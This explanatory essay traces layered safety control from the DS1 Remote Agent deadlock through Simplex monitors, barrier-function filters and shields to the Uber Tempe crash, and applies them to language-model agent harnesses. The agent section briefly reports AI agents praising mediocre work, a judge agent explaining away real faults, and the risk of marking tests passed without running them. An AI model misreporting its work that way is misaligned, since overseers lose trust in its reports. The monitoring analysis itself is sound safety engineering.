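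The team's account of the flight is *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, by Nayak, Bernard and colleagues. The Remote Agent took over on Monday 17 May. It made a new plan after a simulated fault in a camera switch, photographed asteroids and started the ion engine. At about seven the next morning, people on the ground realised that it had not sent the command to stop the engine. The executive was stuck, but the spacecraft and the rest of the Remote Agent were working normally.

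Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, explain the fault. Two tasks took turns, and each woke the other with a signal. Before going to sleep, the first task looked at a counter to see whether a signal had arrived while it was busy. In flight, the following happened:

1. The first task checked the counter, found no new signal and prepared to sleep.
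2. Before it fell asleep, the second task sent its signal and began waiting for a reply. The counter went up, but the first task had already checked it.
3. The first task went to sleep, waiting for a signal that had already come.
4. The first task would reply only after waking, and the second would signal again only after a reply, so neither ran again.

Programmers call this a *deadlock*. To prevent it, they put the check and the sleep inside a *critical section*, a stretch of code that other tasks cannot interrupt. The executive's code lacked one at this point.

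Both tasks ran as instructed, but the fault was in the hand-over between them. Nayak and colleagues place both tasks inside the executive, so the fault was strictly within one layer. It still disabled the other layers, because their results reached the spacecraft only through the executive. Livingstone could not help because it diagnosed devices, and the engine was correctly carrying out the last command it had received.

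The executive also broke Gat's rule about detecting failures, because a task waiting for a signal it had missed looked just like one waiting normally. A time limit on the wait would probably have fixed this, because the task would have woken, rechecked the counter and found that it had changed.

The engineers found the cause by Tuesday afternoon and wrote a correction. Project managers decided not to send it because it had received little testing and the deadlock was unlikely to recur. On Friday the Remote Agent ran a new six-hour programme and completed the remaining 30% of its test objectives. During that run a fault occurred at the boundary between layers when software outside the Remote Agent failed to confirm that the ion engine had changed state. The Remote Agent correctly stopped the start-up sequence in response. Its record of the spacecraft's state was then wrong, but this did no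 harm.

### Why testing missed the deadlock

The deadlock had not occurred in more than 300 hours of system tests, during which the two tasks had gone through the same exchange thousands of times. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because after 3,000 exchanges without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000 at the usual 95% confidence level. Even that bound holds only if the timing in flight matches the timing on the ground. The order in which tasks run depends on small details of the computer and its workload, and the testers had not anticipated the conditions that arose in flight.

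Havelund and colleagues had found an equivalent error two years earlier in another part of the executive. They used a *model checker*, a program that goes through every possible order of events in a simplified version of the code. The part they examined included a background task that slept until one of two tables changed and then checked that the tables agreed. A change could arrive just after the task had decided to sleep, as in the later deadlock. They suggested a critical section then too. Building the simplified version took about 12 person-weeks, and checking it took at most 20 seconds of computing time.

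The group behind the 1997 study did not extend it to the rest of the executive because they were evaluating the method and lacked the staff to do more. The faulty code also did not exist until after the study ended. When the group examined the executive again after the flight, without being told where the fault was, they found it in a weekend, partly because they recognised the pattern. This suggests that searching the rest of the code for similar errors after finding one would be an easier precaution.

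Gat, who now goes by Ron Garret, gave another part of the explanation on the podcast CoRecursive. ESL's designers had a formal proof that programs written with its own constructs could not deadlock. A colleague could not get those constructs to do what he needed, so he called a lower-level function and bypassed the guarantee. Garret accepts the blame for not making the restriction clear. He also remembers that the team freed the executive by sending the missing event, and that the original run then continued. Nayak and colleagues, who wrote within weeks of the flight, say the team stopped the run. Their version is more likely to be right, since Garret says his memory of the details is fuzzy.

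The spacecraft was in little danger because either the ground controllers or its own fault protection could disable the whole experiment with a single command. All messages between the Remote Agent and the rest of the spacecraft passed through a small manager program in the ordinary flight software. To end the experiment, the manager cut off those messages and then stopped the Remote Agent. This required nothing from the executive, so the controllers could regain control of the spacecraft before anyone understood the fault.

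### The sequencer in a language-model agent

In a language-model agent, the ordinary software around the model, which engineers call the *harness*, performs many of the sequencer's functions. Alenezi puts the same functions in a control layer outside the model. This layer can retry a failed call after increasingly long delays and stop calling a service that keeps failing. It also limits the number of steps, and when the agent reaches the limit, it falls back to a reduced service and refers the problem to someone else. Alenezi offers this as a reference design and does not measure its performance.

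| Sequencer's job | In a robot | In a language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Recover from a failure | Try another attachment point | Repeat the call after a delay |
| Give up | Leave a door after a time limit | Stop after a maximum number of steps |
| Remember progress | Record which doors it has tried | Keep a log outside the model |
| Pass a problem up | Request a new plan | Return the error to the model or refer it to a person |

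In the usual agent loop, as in ATLANTIS, ordinary software calls the slow planner. But the ATLANTIS sequencer used a plan as advice, whereas a harness normally executes any tool call the model proposes unless a check stops it.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains why the company moved its agents' memory out of the harness. At first, the harness, the session log and the workspace where the agent ran code shared one container, a sealed-off environment on a server. If the container failed, the session was lost. When something went wrong, engineers couldn't tell from outside whether the cause was a bug in the harness, a lost network message or a failed container. Anthropic then separated the harness, log and workspace. If the harness crashes, a new one reads the log and resumes from the last recorded event. If the workspace fails, the harness reports an error to the model, which decides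 whether to try again.

Recovery from a log has a gap like the one in the Remote Agent. Suppose a harness sends a payment and crashes before recording it. The new harness finds no payment in the log, so the agent may pay again. Repeating a step that only reads a file would do no harm. For payments, the harness needs to record each attempt before making it, and the payment service needs a way to recognise a repeated request.

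Hand-over faults of this kind have already reached users. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a March 2026 change meant to save time when somebody returned to a session after more than an hour. The harness was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, but a bug made it do so again at every later turn. The model kept editing files and running commands with less and less record of its reasons, and users complained that it was forgetful and repetitive.

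The bug arose where the harness's management of the conversation interacted with the model and Anthropic's interface for calling it, neither of which had changed. It passed several code reviews and automated tests, partly because it affected only sessions that had been idle, and engineers needed more than a week to find the cause. The Remote Agent's deadlock stopped the executive, and people noticed within hours. A fault that removes part of an agent's memory but lets it keep working is harder to spot, because the agent still produces plausible actions.

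### When the model is its own sequencer

Developers can also leave the sequencing to the model, which then decides what to do next, whether a step has worked and when the job is finished. Anthropic reports several problems with this in long programming tasks. Models lost track of the work as their context, the text they can take into account at once, filled up. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish early when it seemed to be nearing the limit of its context. When agents assessed their own work, they praised it confidently even where a person could see it was mediocre.

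The last of these problems undermines the failure detection that Gat's sequencer depends on. A sequencer can recover from a failed step only if something reports the failure, and here the component that failed is also the one responsible for reporting it. Anthropic's engineers therefore had a second agent judge the work by clicking through the finished program as a user would. At first this agent was too lenient. It found real faults, explained them away as unimportant and approved the work. It became useful after the engineers revised its instructions several times.

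In one comparison, a single agent and a team of a planner, a builder and a judge received the same request for a program that makes video games. The single agent's program looked right, but its games did not respond to the controls. The team's games worked, at more than 20 times the cost. The comparison covered only one request, and the team also worked from a much more detailed specification, so the result does not show how much the separate judge contributed.

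Task records can also sit outside the model. AI Engineer (2026), a conference organiser, describes a first agent that turns a request into a list of features, a progress file and a marker for each feature showing whether it passes its tests. A new agent can read these files and continue the work. The markers are less reliable if the model can mark a feature as passed without running the test, because they may then record only the model's judgement of its own work.

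Some of this support becomes unnecessary as models improve. Anthropic cleared the context and started afresh to keep Sonnet 4.5 on task, but found that Opus 4.5 did not need this. With Opus 4.6, its engineers also stopped dividing the work into short stages. They kept the planner and the judge, though the judge was worth its cost only on tasks near the limit of what the model could do alone.

A time limit, by contrast, is still necessary with a better model. The model does nothing between calls, so if a tool never returns a result, the model cannot detect the delay or choose another approach. Software outside the model has to end the wait.

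## Switching to a fallback or correcting the command

A time limit does not help when a controller responds on time with a command that would drive the robot into a wall. Subsumption does not generally prevent this either, because a higher layer can suppress a lower layer's warning. In another family of designs, a capable controller that nobody can fully verify runs the machine most of the time, and a simpler, trusted component overrules it when necessary, either by switching to a different controller or by correcting the command.

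### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha, a computer scientist, and colleagues developed the best-known switching design, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s. According to Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, its original purpose was to let engineers try out new, complex controllers on safety-critical machines. It has three parts:

- The *main controller* performs well, but engineers have not proved it safe. It may be a neural network, a planner or a person.
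- The *fallback* is a simpler controller that engineers have verified. It may do nothing except brake.
- The *monitor* checks the machine at regular intervals and decides which of the two is in control.

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that the safety proof does not get harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat it when they change that controller. This makes the design attractive when the main controller is a neural network. They add that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller, even with a monitor. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, still choose Simplex as the run-time layer for vehicles and robots that use large pretrained models.

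The monitor's decision depends on two sets of states. The *safe set* contains the states that count as acceptable, such as every position in which a car is not touching a wall. A *recoverable state* is one from which the fallback can keep the machine inside the safe set from then on. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything, so its state is acceptable, but no braking can prevent the crash. (Terms vary, and Hobbs and colleagues use "safe set" for the recoverable states.)

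A monitor therefore acts too late if it waits until the system is in an unacceptable or unrecoverable state. The main controller may stay in control only while every state it could reach before the next check is recoverable.

### How far from the wall to switch

Suppose a robot is heading for a wall at speed *v*. The fallback can brake at *b*, the main controller can accelerate at up to *a*, and the monitor checks every *T* seconds. The worst the main controller can do between two checks is accelerate the whole time. The robot then covers *vT* + *aT*²/2 and reaches a speed of *v* + *aT*, from which it still has to stop. The monitor must switch when the distance to the wall falls to

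*d* = *vT* + *aT*²/2 + (*v* + *aT*)²/(2*b*)

With *v* = 2 m/s, *b* = 2 m/s² and *a* = 1 m/s², the bare stopping distance, *v*²/(2*b*), is 1 m. If the monitor checks every half second, it has to switch at 2.69 m. If it switched only at 1 m, a check at 1.1 m would not trigger the switch, and half a second later the robot would be 10 cm from the wall and still moving at 2 m/s. With a check every twentieth of a second, the switching distance falls to 1.15 m, so the main controller can work much closer to the wall.

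This calculation assumes that the fallback starts braking at the moment of the check. Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *SOTER*, a programming framework for robots, allow for a fallback that runs on its own timetable and may start up to one interval later. Their monitor looks two intervals ahead, which has a large effect if checks are slow:

| Time between checks | Switching distance | Switching distance if the fallback may start one interval late |
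|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 1.15 m | 1.31 m |
| 0.5 s | 2.69 m | 4.75 m |

This formula uses only one fact about the main controller, its maximum acceleration. Desai and colleagues likewise treat the main controller as a black box and need only the set of commands it could issue. The monitor is therefore conservative, allowing for full acceleration even if the main controller is about to brake.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a less cautious version in which the monitor examines the actual command. Suppose the robot is 2.5 m from the wall and the monitor checks every half second. If the command is to hold 2 m/s, the robot will be 1.5 m away at the next check and will need 1 m to stop, so the monitor accepts it. If the command is to accelerate, the robot will be 1.38 m away and will need 1.56 m, so the monitor rejects it. This version works only if the monitor checks each command before it reaches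 the motors and the command stays fixed until the next check.

A simple formula can give the recoverable states near a wall, but for an aircraft or a walking robot they can be very hard to calculate. Engineers can calculate a region of recoverable states in advance, which makes each check fast. But *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that such checks become overcautious if the region is too restrictive. Alternatively, at every check, the monitor can predict the result of the proposed command, then simulate the fallback from there until the machine reaches a state that engineers know to be safe, such as standing still. This adapts better to a changing environment but takes more computation, and prediction errors grow with the length of the simulated manoeuvre.

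Simulation also removes the need for a trustworthy fallback. The monitor approves a step only after it has found a complete escape path, and it stores that path. If the fallback later fails to produce a new one, the machine can follow the last path that passed the check.

### Handing control back

A monitor also needs a rule for returning control. The simplest rule, which Hobbs and colleagues call *unlatched*, is to return it as soon as the switching condition no longer holds. This can make the machine alternate rapidly between its two controllers.

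The robot facing the wall has this problem. It starts braking 2.69 m from the wall, and at the next check, half a second later, it is 1.94 m away and moving at 1 m/s. The switching distance at that speed is 1.19 m, so an unlatched monitor would immediately return control to the main controller, which could then accelerate towards the wall until the monitor intervened again.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) describes a design that returns control to the main controller only when the machine is far enough inside the recoverable region that the monitor will not need to intervene again for several checks. If the robot must be safe for two intervals of the worst possible behaviour, then at 1 m/s it needs 2.5 m between itself and the wall, more than it has, so the fallback keeps control. Half a second later the robot is standing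 still 1.69 m from the wall and needs only 0.75 m, so the main controller can resume.

A rule can also be too strict. If the robot had to be safe for four intervals, it would need 3 m of clearance even when standing still. A fallback that only brakes can never move it further from the wall, so the main controller would never regain control. Desai and colleagues prevent this by separately requiring that the fallback always bring the machine, within a finite time, to a state where the main controller can take over again. Their safety proof does not need this condition, so it would also cover a robot that stayed still forever.

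Other *latched* designs hold the fallback until a further condition is met. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) holds it for a minimum time so that the machine settles before control returns. Auto GCAS, which pulls fighter aircraft out of dives, holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a collision-free course. Some systems hold the fallback until a person ends it.

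A machine with several monitors can also have conflicting fallbacks, so the arbitration problem can return among the trusted components. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of an aircraft that is about to both hit the ground and cross a forbidden boundary. One design deals with the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would, and may cross the boundary while climbing. A combined monitor could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs much more to develop.

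### Correcting a command instead of replacing it

Switching to a fallback is abrupt. A robot moving slightly too fast brakes fully, and the fallback discards the main controller's command. A *safety filter* instead makes the smallest change to the proposed command that keeps the machine in the safe set.

Many filters use a *control barrier function*. This is a number *h*, calculated from the machine's state, that is positive inside the region where the machine has to stay, zero at its edge and negative outside. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, set out the theory. In its simplest form, the condition on every command is

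d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*

where α is a positive constant. The machine may approach the edge, but the permitted rate shrinks in proportion to *h* and reaches zero at the edge itself. Ames and colleagues prove that a machine that starts inside the region and always obeys the condition stays inside, provided that *h* is a valid barrier function. To be valid, *h* must leave at least one possible command that satisfies the condition in every state. The filter then picks the permitted command closest to the one requested.

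In the simplest case, the filter controls a robot's speed directly and has to keep it at least *d*_min from a wall. Then *h* = *d* − *d*_min, and since *h* falls at the robot's speed, the condition becomes

*v* ≤ α(*d* − *d*_min)

With α = 1 per second and *d*_min = 0.5 m, the filter responds to a steady request for 2 m/s as follows:

| Distance from the wall | Speed limit | Command |
|---|---|---|
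| 3 m | 2.5 m/s | 2 m/s, unchanged |
| 2.5 m | 2 m/s | 2 m/s, unchanged |
| 1 m | 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 0.6 m | 0.1 m/s | 0.1 m/s |
| 0.4 m | −0.1 m/s | back away at 0.1 m/s |

In the last row, the robot has already left the region, perhaps because of a sensor error, and the same condition brings it back. Ames and colleagues regard this as a practical advantage, since noise and modelling errors can push a real machine out.

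The filter limits only the robot's speed towards the wall. If the robot is 1 m away and is commanded to move at 2 m/s at 45 degrees to the wall, the filter cuts its speed towards the wall from 1.41 to 0.5 m/s and leaves its speed along the wall at 1.41 m/s. The filter doesn't change commands that are already safe, whereas Arkin's force addition would push the robot away from an obstacle within range even if its course was safe.

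The constant α sets how early the filter acts. At α = 1, it begins to slow a robot moving at 2 m/s when the wall is 2.5 m away, and the required deceleration is α*v, or 2 m/s². At α = 4, it begins when the wall is 1 m away, and the required deceleration is 8 m/s². The robot in the earlier example can brake at only 2 m/s², so it would come to rest touching the wall, even though the formula is meant to keep it half a metre away.

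That failure comes from treating speed as something a controller can set instantly. *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control* (2026) works through the speed-controlled case and then calls it unrealistic, because real machines usually take commands for force or acceleration. A more realistic barrier subtracts the braking distance, as in *Multi-Agent Obstacle Avoidance using Velocity Obstacles and Control Barrier Functions* (2024). For a robot facing a wall, it is

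*h* = *d* − δ − *v*²/(2*b*)

where δ is a safety margin. With a margin of 0.5 m, a robot moving at 2 m/s reaches *h* = 0 at 1.5 m, the margin plus its 1 m stopping distance. This is the same idea of a recoverable state that Simplex uses, written as a number. Mehmood and colleagues accordingly use barrier functions inside a Simplex design, both to decide when to switch and to choose the fallback's commands.

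Hobbs and colleagues simulated both approaches on a simple vehicle whose main controller kept accelerating towards an obstacle. Both prevented the collision and let the vehicle reach much the same states. The switching design jumped from full acceleration to full deceleration, while the filter, which corrects the command, intervened gradually and kept the vehicle slightly further from the obstacle. However, the filter needs more calculation, and there may be no command that satisfies all its conditions, so Hobbs and colleagues recommend keeping a fallback for that case.

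### Filters on real and simulated robots

The theory assumes that the filter updates its command continuously, but a computer holds each command until the next update. If the speed-controlled robot is 1 m from the wall and the filter updates only every 1.5 seconds, the robot would travel 0.75 m at the commanded 0.5 m/s before the next update. It would end up 25 cm from the wall, half the minimum distance. *Can I join you?* (2026) describes a filter for groups of humanoid robots that holds each command in this way and can account for only a fixed number of the nearest obstacles. The paper presents the filter as a safety intervention and does not claim that it guarantees freedom from collisions.

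A physical margin can keep a small barrier violation from causing a collision. *A Closed-Form Dual-Barrier CBF Safety Filter for Holonomic Robots* (2026) reports three flights in which a drone explored a hall for up to two minutes without touching anything. The barrier was set to keep the drone's centre at least 35 cm from obstacles. In one flight that distance briefly fell to 25 cm and the barrier value *h* became negative, but the drone's radius was 22 cm, so it still cleared the obstacle by 3 cm. Three flights are too few to tell how often a violation would exceed the margin.

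*Layered Safety* (2026) compares fast and slow filters in tests where dodgeballs were rolled at a four-legged robot. A filter that predicted future motion failed on its own because it updated too slowly. A fast filter that used only the present state was robust but interfered inefficiently with the robot's task. Running the slow filter above the fast one gave the highest success rate, both in these tests and when a yoga ball was rolled at a humanoid robot at 1.1 m/s. This arrangement applies the old division between planner and reactive controller within the safety system.

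A filter has more to correct when the controller is learned. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) tests a filter on a robot arm whose neural network turns camera images and written instructions into movements. Collisions with moving hazards fell from 66% of episodes to 27%, and the share of episodes in which the arm finished its task safely rose from 29% to 50%. When only recorded contacts are counted as collisions, the rate fell from 54% to 13%. Overall task success barely changed, so the filter did not reduce collisions by stopping the arm from working. Even the 13% contact rate falls far short of the safety the theorem guarantees when its assumptions hold.

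### Shields for discrete actions

A filter can reduce a speed command from 2 m/s to 0.5 m/s, but it cannot scale down a discrete command such as "turn left". For a controller that chooses from a list of discrete actions, the equivalent of a filter is a *shield*, which blocks actions that would lead to a violation and substitutes a permitted one.

A shield also has to account for an action's later consequences. Suppose a delivery robot must never run out of power away from its charger, and every step, including waiting, uses one unit of charge. The robot is three moves from the charger and has four units left. Moving towards the charger would leave it two moves away with three units. Waiting would leave it three moves away with three units, just enough to get back. Moving away would leave it four moves away with three units. Moving away doesn't break the rule immediately, but it makes a violation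 certain, so the shield blocks it and substitutes one of the other two actions.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) introduced a way to build shields automatically for systems that learn by trial and error. The designer writes the safety rules in temporal logic, a formal language for describing sequences of events, and supplies a simplified model of the environment. An algorithm then builds the shield from the rules and the model. An example rule in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) forbids the controller from choosing a certain action three times in a row, a restriction that no simple speed limit could express.

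Like the Simplex monitor, a shield does not depend on how the learner works. It improved learning in most of the 2017 experiments. Its main drawback is that someone has to supply at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe in which states. The 2017 paper argues that this requirement is unavoidable. Tool calls are also discrete actions, so a shield is the closest of these designs to a check on a software agent. However, the charger example was easy only because the effect of every action was known exactly.

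### Simplex around a neural network

Nesti and colleagues built two Simplex systems with neural networks as the main controllers. In each, a single chip ran two isolated virtual machines. One ran the network, and the other ran the monitor and the fallback and had the only connection to the motors.

Their first machine was a Furuta pendulum, a pole that swings freely at the end of a motor-driven arm and falls unless the controller keeps balancing it. The recoverable region has no exact formula, so the team fitted an ellipsoid inside it and calculated an index that was 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the ellipsoid's edge. The monitor checked this index every 2 milliseconds. If the index reached 1, the fallback took over and kept control until the index fell below 0.1. In a test, somebody pushed the pole hard enough that the network began to lose control of it. The fallback took over and steadied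 the pole, and then the network resumed.

The monitor also checked that the network's output was fresh, so a late answer could trigger the fallback too. In 10,000 measurements, the slowest round trip to the network took 3.98 milliseconds, just under the limit of 4.

Nesti and colleagues acknowledge a gap in the pendulum's monitor. It checked the current state but not the state that the network's next command would produce, so one bad command could in principle carry the pole beyond recovery before the next check. They left out the prediction because computing time was short, the ellipsoid was much smaller than the true recoverable region, and the problem never occurred in their experiments. The compromise is sensible for a laboratory pendulum, but it replaces the Simplex guarantee with a judgement that the margin is large enough.

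The second machine was a wheeled rover that drove along a corridor using a laser scanner. As it approached an obstacle, the monitor limited its speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and then stopped it until a person allowed it to continue. The team set the speed limits by experiment because the wheels slipped on the floor. When they drove the rover toward a wall at close to its top speed of 3 m/s, it stopped in time. When they threw a cardboard box in front of it, the monitor triggered a stop within the scanner's 100-millisecond cycle.

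They also simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands. The rover weaved more but finished the course, with the monitor slowing it near the walls. The team had set small safety distances at the sides to avoid needless stops in a narrow corridor, and justified this partly by the network's normal limit of 1 m/s. The attack removes that limit, which exposes a weakness in the design, since the protection at the sides relied on the untrusted network's speed limit. The paper describes individual runs and gives no failure rate.

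### What the guarantee assumes

Simplex guarantees that a machine that starts in a recoverable state never leaves the safe set, whatever the main controller does. This guarantee holds only if the model of the machine is correct, the sensors measure its state correctly, the safe set includes everything that matters, and the fallback works. The monitor and fallback must also run on time.

A small error can break the guarantee even when the monitor applies its rule perfectly. Suppose the monitor on the robot facing the wall checks every twentieth of a second and switches at 1.15 m, but a wet floor has halved the braking to 1 m/s². The robot now needs 2 m to stop and hits the wall at 1.3 m/s. If the floor is dry but the distance sensor reads 20 cm too long, the robot starts braking at 95 cm and hits the wall at about 0.45 m/s.

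Engineers can allow for such errors by specifying a range of conditions and requiring recovery in the worst of them. If the monitor assumes braking of only 1 m/s², it switches at 2.20 m, nearly twice as early, and the guarantee then covers wet floors but not ice.

Moving obstacles need a model too. Mehmood and colleagues prove that a group of robots will not collide if each takes half the responsibility for keeping every pair apart. The proof requires every robot to run the same system, so it does not cover a person walking through the group. To simplify the drone case study of their framework, Desai and colleagues assumed that obstacles were fixed at known positions, that there was no wind, and that the software estimating the drone's state could be trusted.

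The requirement to run on time is easy to overlook because it concerns the computer, not the robot. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the main controller. If an operating-system fault crashes the monitor or the fallback, the guarantee no longer holds. Nesti and colleagues reduce this risk by using separate virtual machines.

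### Safe driving that fails the mission

Tsai and Hariri (2026) examine the remaining assumptions, that the safe set is complete and that the fallback works, in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*. In their simulations, a car had to pass certain checkpoints, keep out of restricted areas and finish within a fuel budget. They inserted faults into the planner's commands, for example by making it skip a checkpoint, so that a command could be safe to drive but still cause the car to fail its mission.

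The car completed 44% of 108 runs with no monitor. It also completed 44% with a conventional Simplex monitor, which checked for collisions and similar dangers. The monitor detected none of the mission faults because its safe set did not include checkpoints or fuel.

A monitor that checked only whether the car was currently breaking a mission rule detected faults in 41% of runs, but success stayed at 44% because the monitor usually intervened too late. Tsai and Hariri's monitor predicted the results of each command several steps ahead and rejected commands that would make the mission impossible. Success rose to 73%, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. With one step of prediction, success was 52%. With four steps it was 72%, and predicting further ahead added almost nothing.

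The monitor also rejected between 1% and 11% of acceptable commands in runs without faults. The false-alarm rate did not rise or fall steadily with the number of steps, and the success rates in those runs appear to come from only a few trials, so the figures are rough at best.

In all 30 runs that still failed, the fallback activated but could not save the mission. It could slow the car and keep it in its lane but could not plan a new route. In 24 of the 30, the car also violated its ordinary driving-safety limits. Tsai and Hariri conclude that the main weakness is recovery rather than detection, although detection was late or absent in nine of the failures.

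Their algorithm suggests another reason. It simulates the planner's command and checks that the car stays within the limits, but it does not simulate the fallback taking over from the resulting state. It can therefore approve a command that keeps the car within the limits but leaves it in a state from which this particular fallback cannot recover, as with the car two feet from the wall.

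## When a reflex should fire

Needless rejections like those of Tsai and Hariri's monitor may be tolerable in a simulation with deliberately inserted faults. But on a real road nearly every command is acceptable, so even a monitor with a very low error rate produces mostly false alarms.

### The arithmetic of rare dangers

Suppose a monitor makes a million decisions, 10 of which involve a real emergency. If it catches 99% of the emergencies and wrongly fires on 0.1% of the other decisions, it raises about 10 true alarms and 1,000 false ones. Only about one alarm in a hundred is real, although the monitor is right 99.9% of the time.

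Making the monitor more sensitive would hardly change this, because it already catches almost every emergency. The false-alarm rate matters much more. For half of the alarms to be real, the monitor could wrongly fire on no more than about one in 100,000 ordinary decisions.

Whether 1,000 false alarms are too many depends on what they cost. If *p* is the probability that the danger is real, firing is worthwhile on average when

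*p* × (cost of a missed emergency) > (1 − *p*) × (cost of a needless intervention)

Here *p* is about 0.01, so for firing to be justified, a missed emergency has to do at least 100 times as much harm as a needless intervention. If a needless stop delays a slow robot by a few seconds and a miss injures somebody, the monitor should clearly fire. The case for firing is weaker for a car, because another car may hit it from behind when it brakes hard for nothing. This comparison also leaves out how people respond to many false alarms.

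A monitor can cut false alarms by checking again before it acts. If its errors were independent and it fired only after two detections in a row, the 1,000 false alarms would fall to about one, and it would still catch 98% of emergencies. But as with Alfred's sonar, whatever caused the first false reading is often still there for the second. The second check also takes time, and a car at 45 mph travels 20 metres every second.

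### The crash in Tempe

Uber built a one-second delay of this kind into the automated cars it tested on public roads. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of them killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the independent US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the crash from the car's recordings.

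The car was a modified Volvo travelling at about 45 mph, with an operator in the driver's seat. Its radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was more than 100 metres away. Most of the time that followed went on working out what she was:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
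| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its classification and its earlier positions. A bicycle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally be heading along that lane. But whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. It could not calculate a speed from a single position, so it usually predicted that the object would stay where it was. The woman's positions, taken together, would have shown her moving steadily across the road.

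The software never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB explains that the design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although operators told investigators they routinely encountered such people during tests.

At 1.5 seconds the software planned to steer around her to the right. At 1.2 seconds it could no longer do so, and it registered an emergency for the first time.

### One second without braking

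Uber's software counted a situation as an emergency if preventing a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, it held back the brakes for one second, a period called "action suppression", while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could also take over during that second. Uber told the investigators that it had added the delay because false alarms might cause the car to make extreme manoeuvres.

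If the car could still avoid the collision within those two limits after that second, it braked as hard as they allowed. If it couldn't, the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, rather than braking hard to lessen the impact.

In Tempe the suppression ended 0.2 seconds before impact, and the alert sounded. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph. The car had slowed by a few miles per hour, but only because it was approaching a planned turn.

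The delay was not the only obstacle to braking. With jerk limited to 5 m/s³, the brakes need 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 m/s², which is longer than the 1.2 seconds that remained. A rough calculation, assuming brakes that respond instantly, shows how much the limits mattered:

- If the car had started braking at 1.2 seconds within its limits, it would have hit her at about 35 mph.
- With a jerk limit of 20 m/s³, which Uber later adopted, the speed would have been about 23 mph.
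- Tempe police estimated that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g, or 9 m/s², on that road. At that rate it needed about 21 metres to stop and had about 22.

The last case leaves almost no margin, and real brakes take time to respond. Still, the limits meant to keep the ride smooth and false alarms harmless also ruled out the only braking that might have stopped the car.

An earlier prediction would have made hard braking unnecessary. Within its own braking limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop from 45 mph, and it was that far from the collision point roughly 2.2 seconds before impact. Under the switching rule for a Simplex monitor, that was the latest moment to brake. The software registered the emergency a second later, so by the time the suppression began, the loss of the tracking history had already left the car too little room to stop within those limits.

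Uber relied on the operator as the main safeguard in emergencies, but the software gave no alert when suppression started. She had been looking down towards her phone for about five seconds and looked up roughly one second before impact. She needed nearly all of that second to start steering, so an alert 1.2 seconds before impact would probably have come too late to prevent the crash. Alerting her at the first confusing classification could have given her enough time, but doing so routinely would also have caused many more alerts on ordinary drives.

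The NTSB gives the operator's distraction as the probable cause and lists Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and people find it hard to keep watching for something that almost never happens. Investigators call this automation complacency. A few months before the crash, Uber had also cut the number of people in each car from two to one.

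### Two braking systems and no rule between them

The Volvo came from the factory with its own reflex, a collision-avoidance system that could detect pedestrians, warn the driver and brake automatically. Uber's software switched this system off whenever the software was driving the car.

Volvo and Uber gave the investigators two reasons for disabling the Volvo system. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the car's brake module could not prioritise between braking commands if both systems sent them. The engineers had no arbitration rule, so they disabled one of the systems. The NTSB criticises Uber for not replacing everything that the Volvo system did.

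Volvo later simulated how its system would have responded, using 20 variations of the woman's speed and direction. It would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before it. In 17 of the variations the car slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulated braking began only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software registered the emergency, so most of the benefit came from braking hard immediately.

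These results are probably optimistic. Volvo was testing its own product, and it assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at constant speed. The car was also travelling at 43 mph, about the highest speed at which the system could respond to pedestrians. In the three variations that ended in a collision, the car would have had to slow by more than 30 mph, but NTSB says the system could reduce speed by at most 28 mph to protect a pedestrian.

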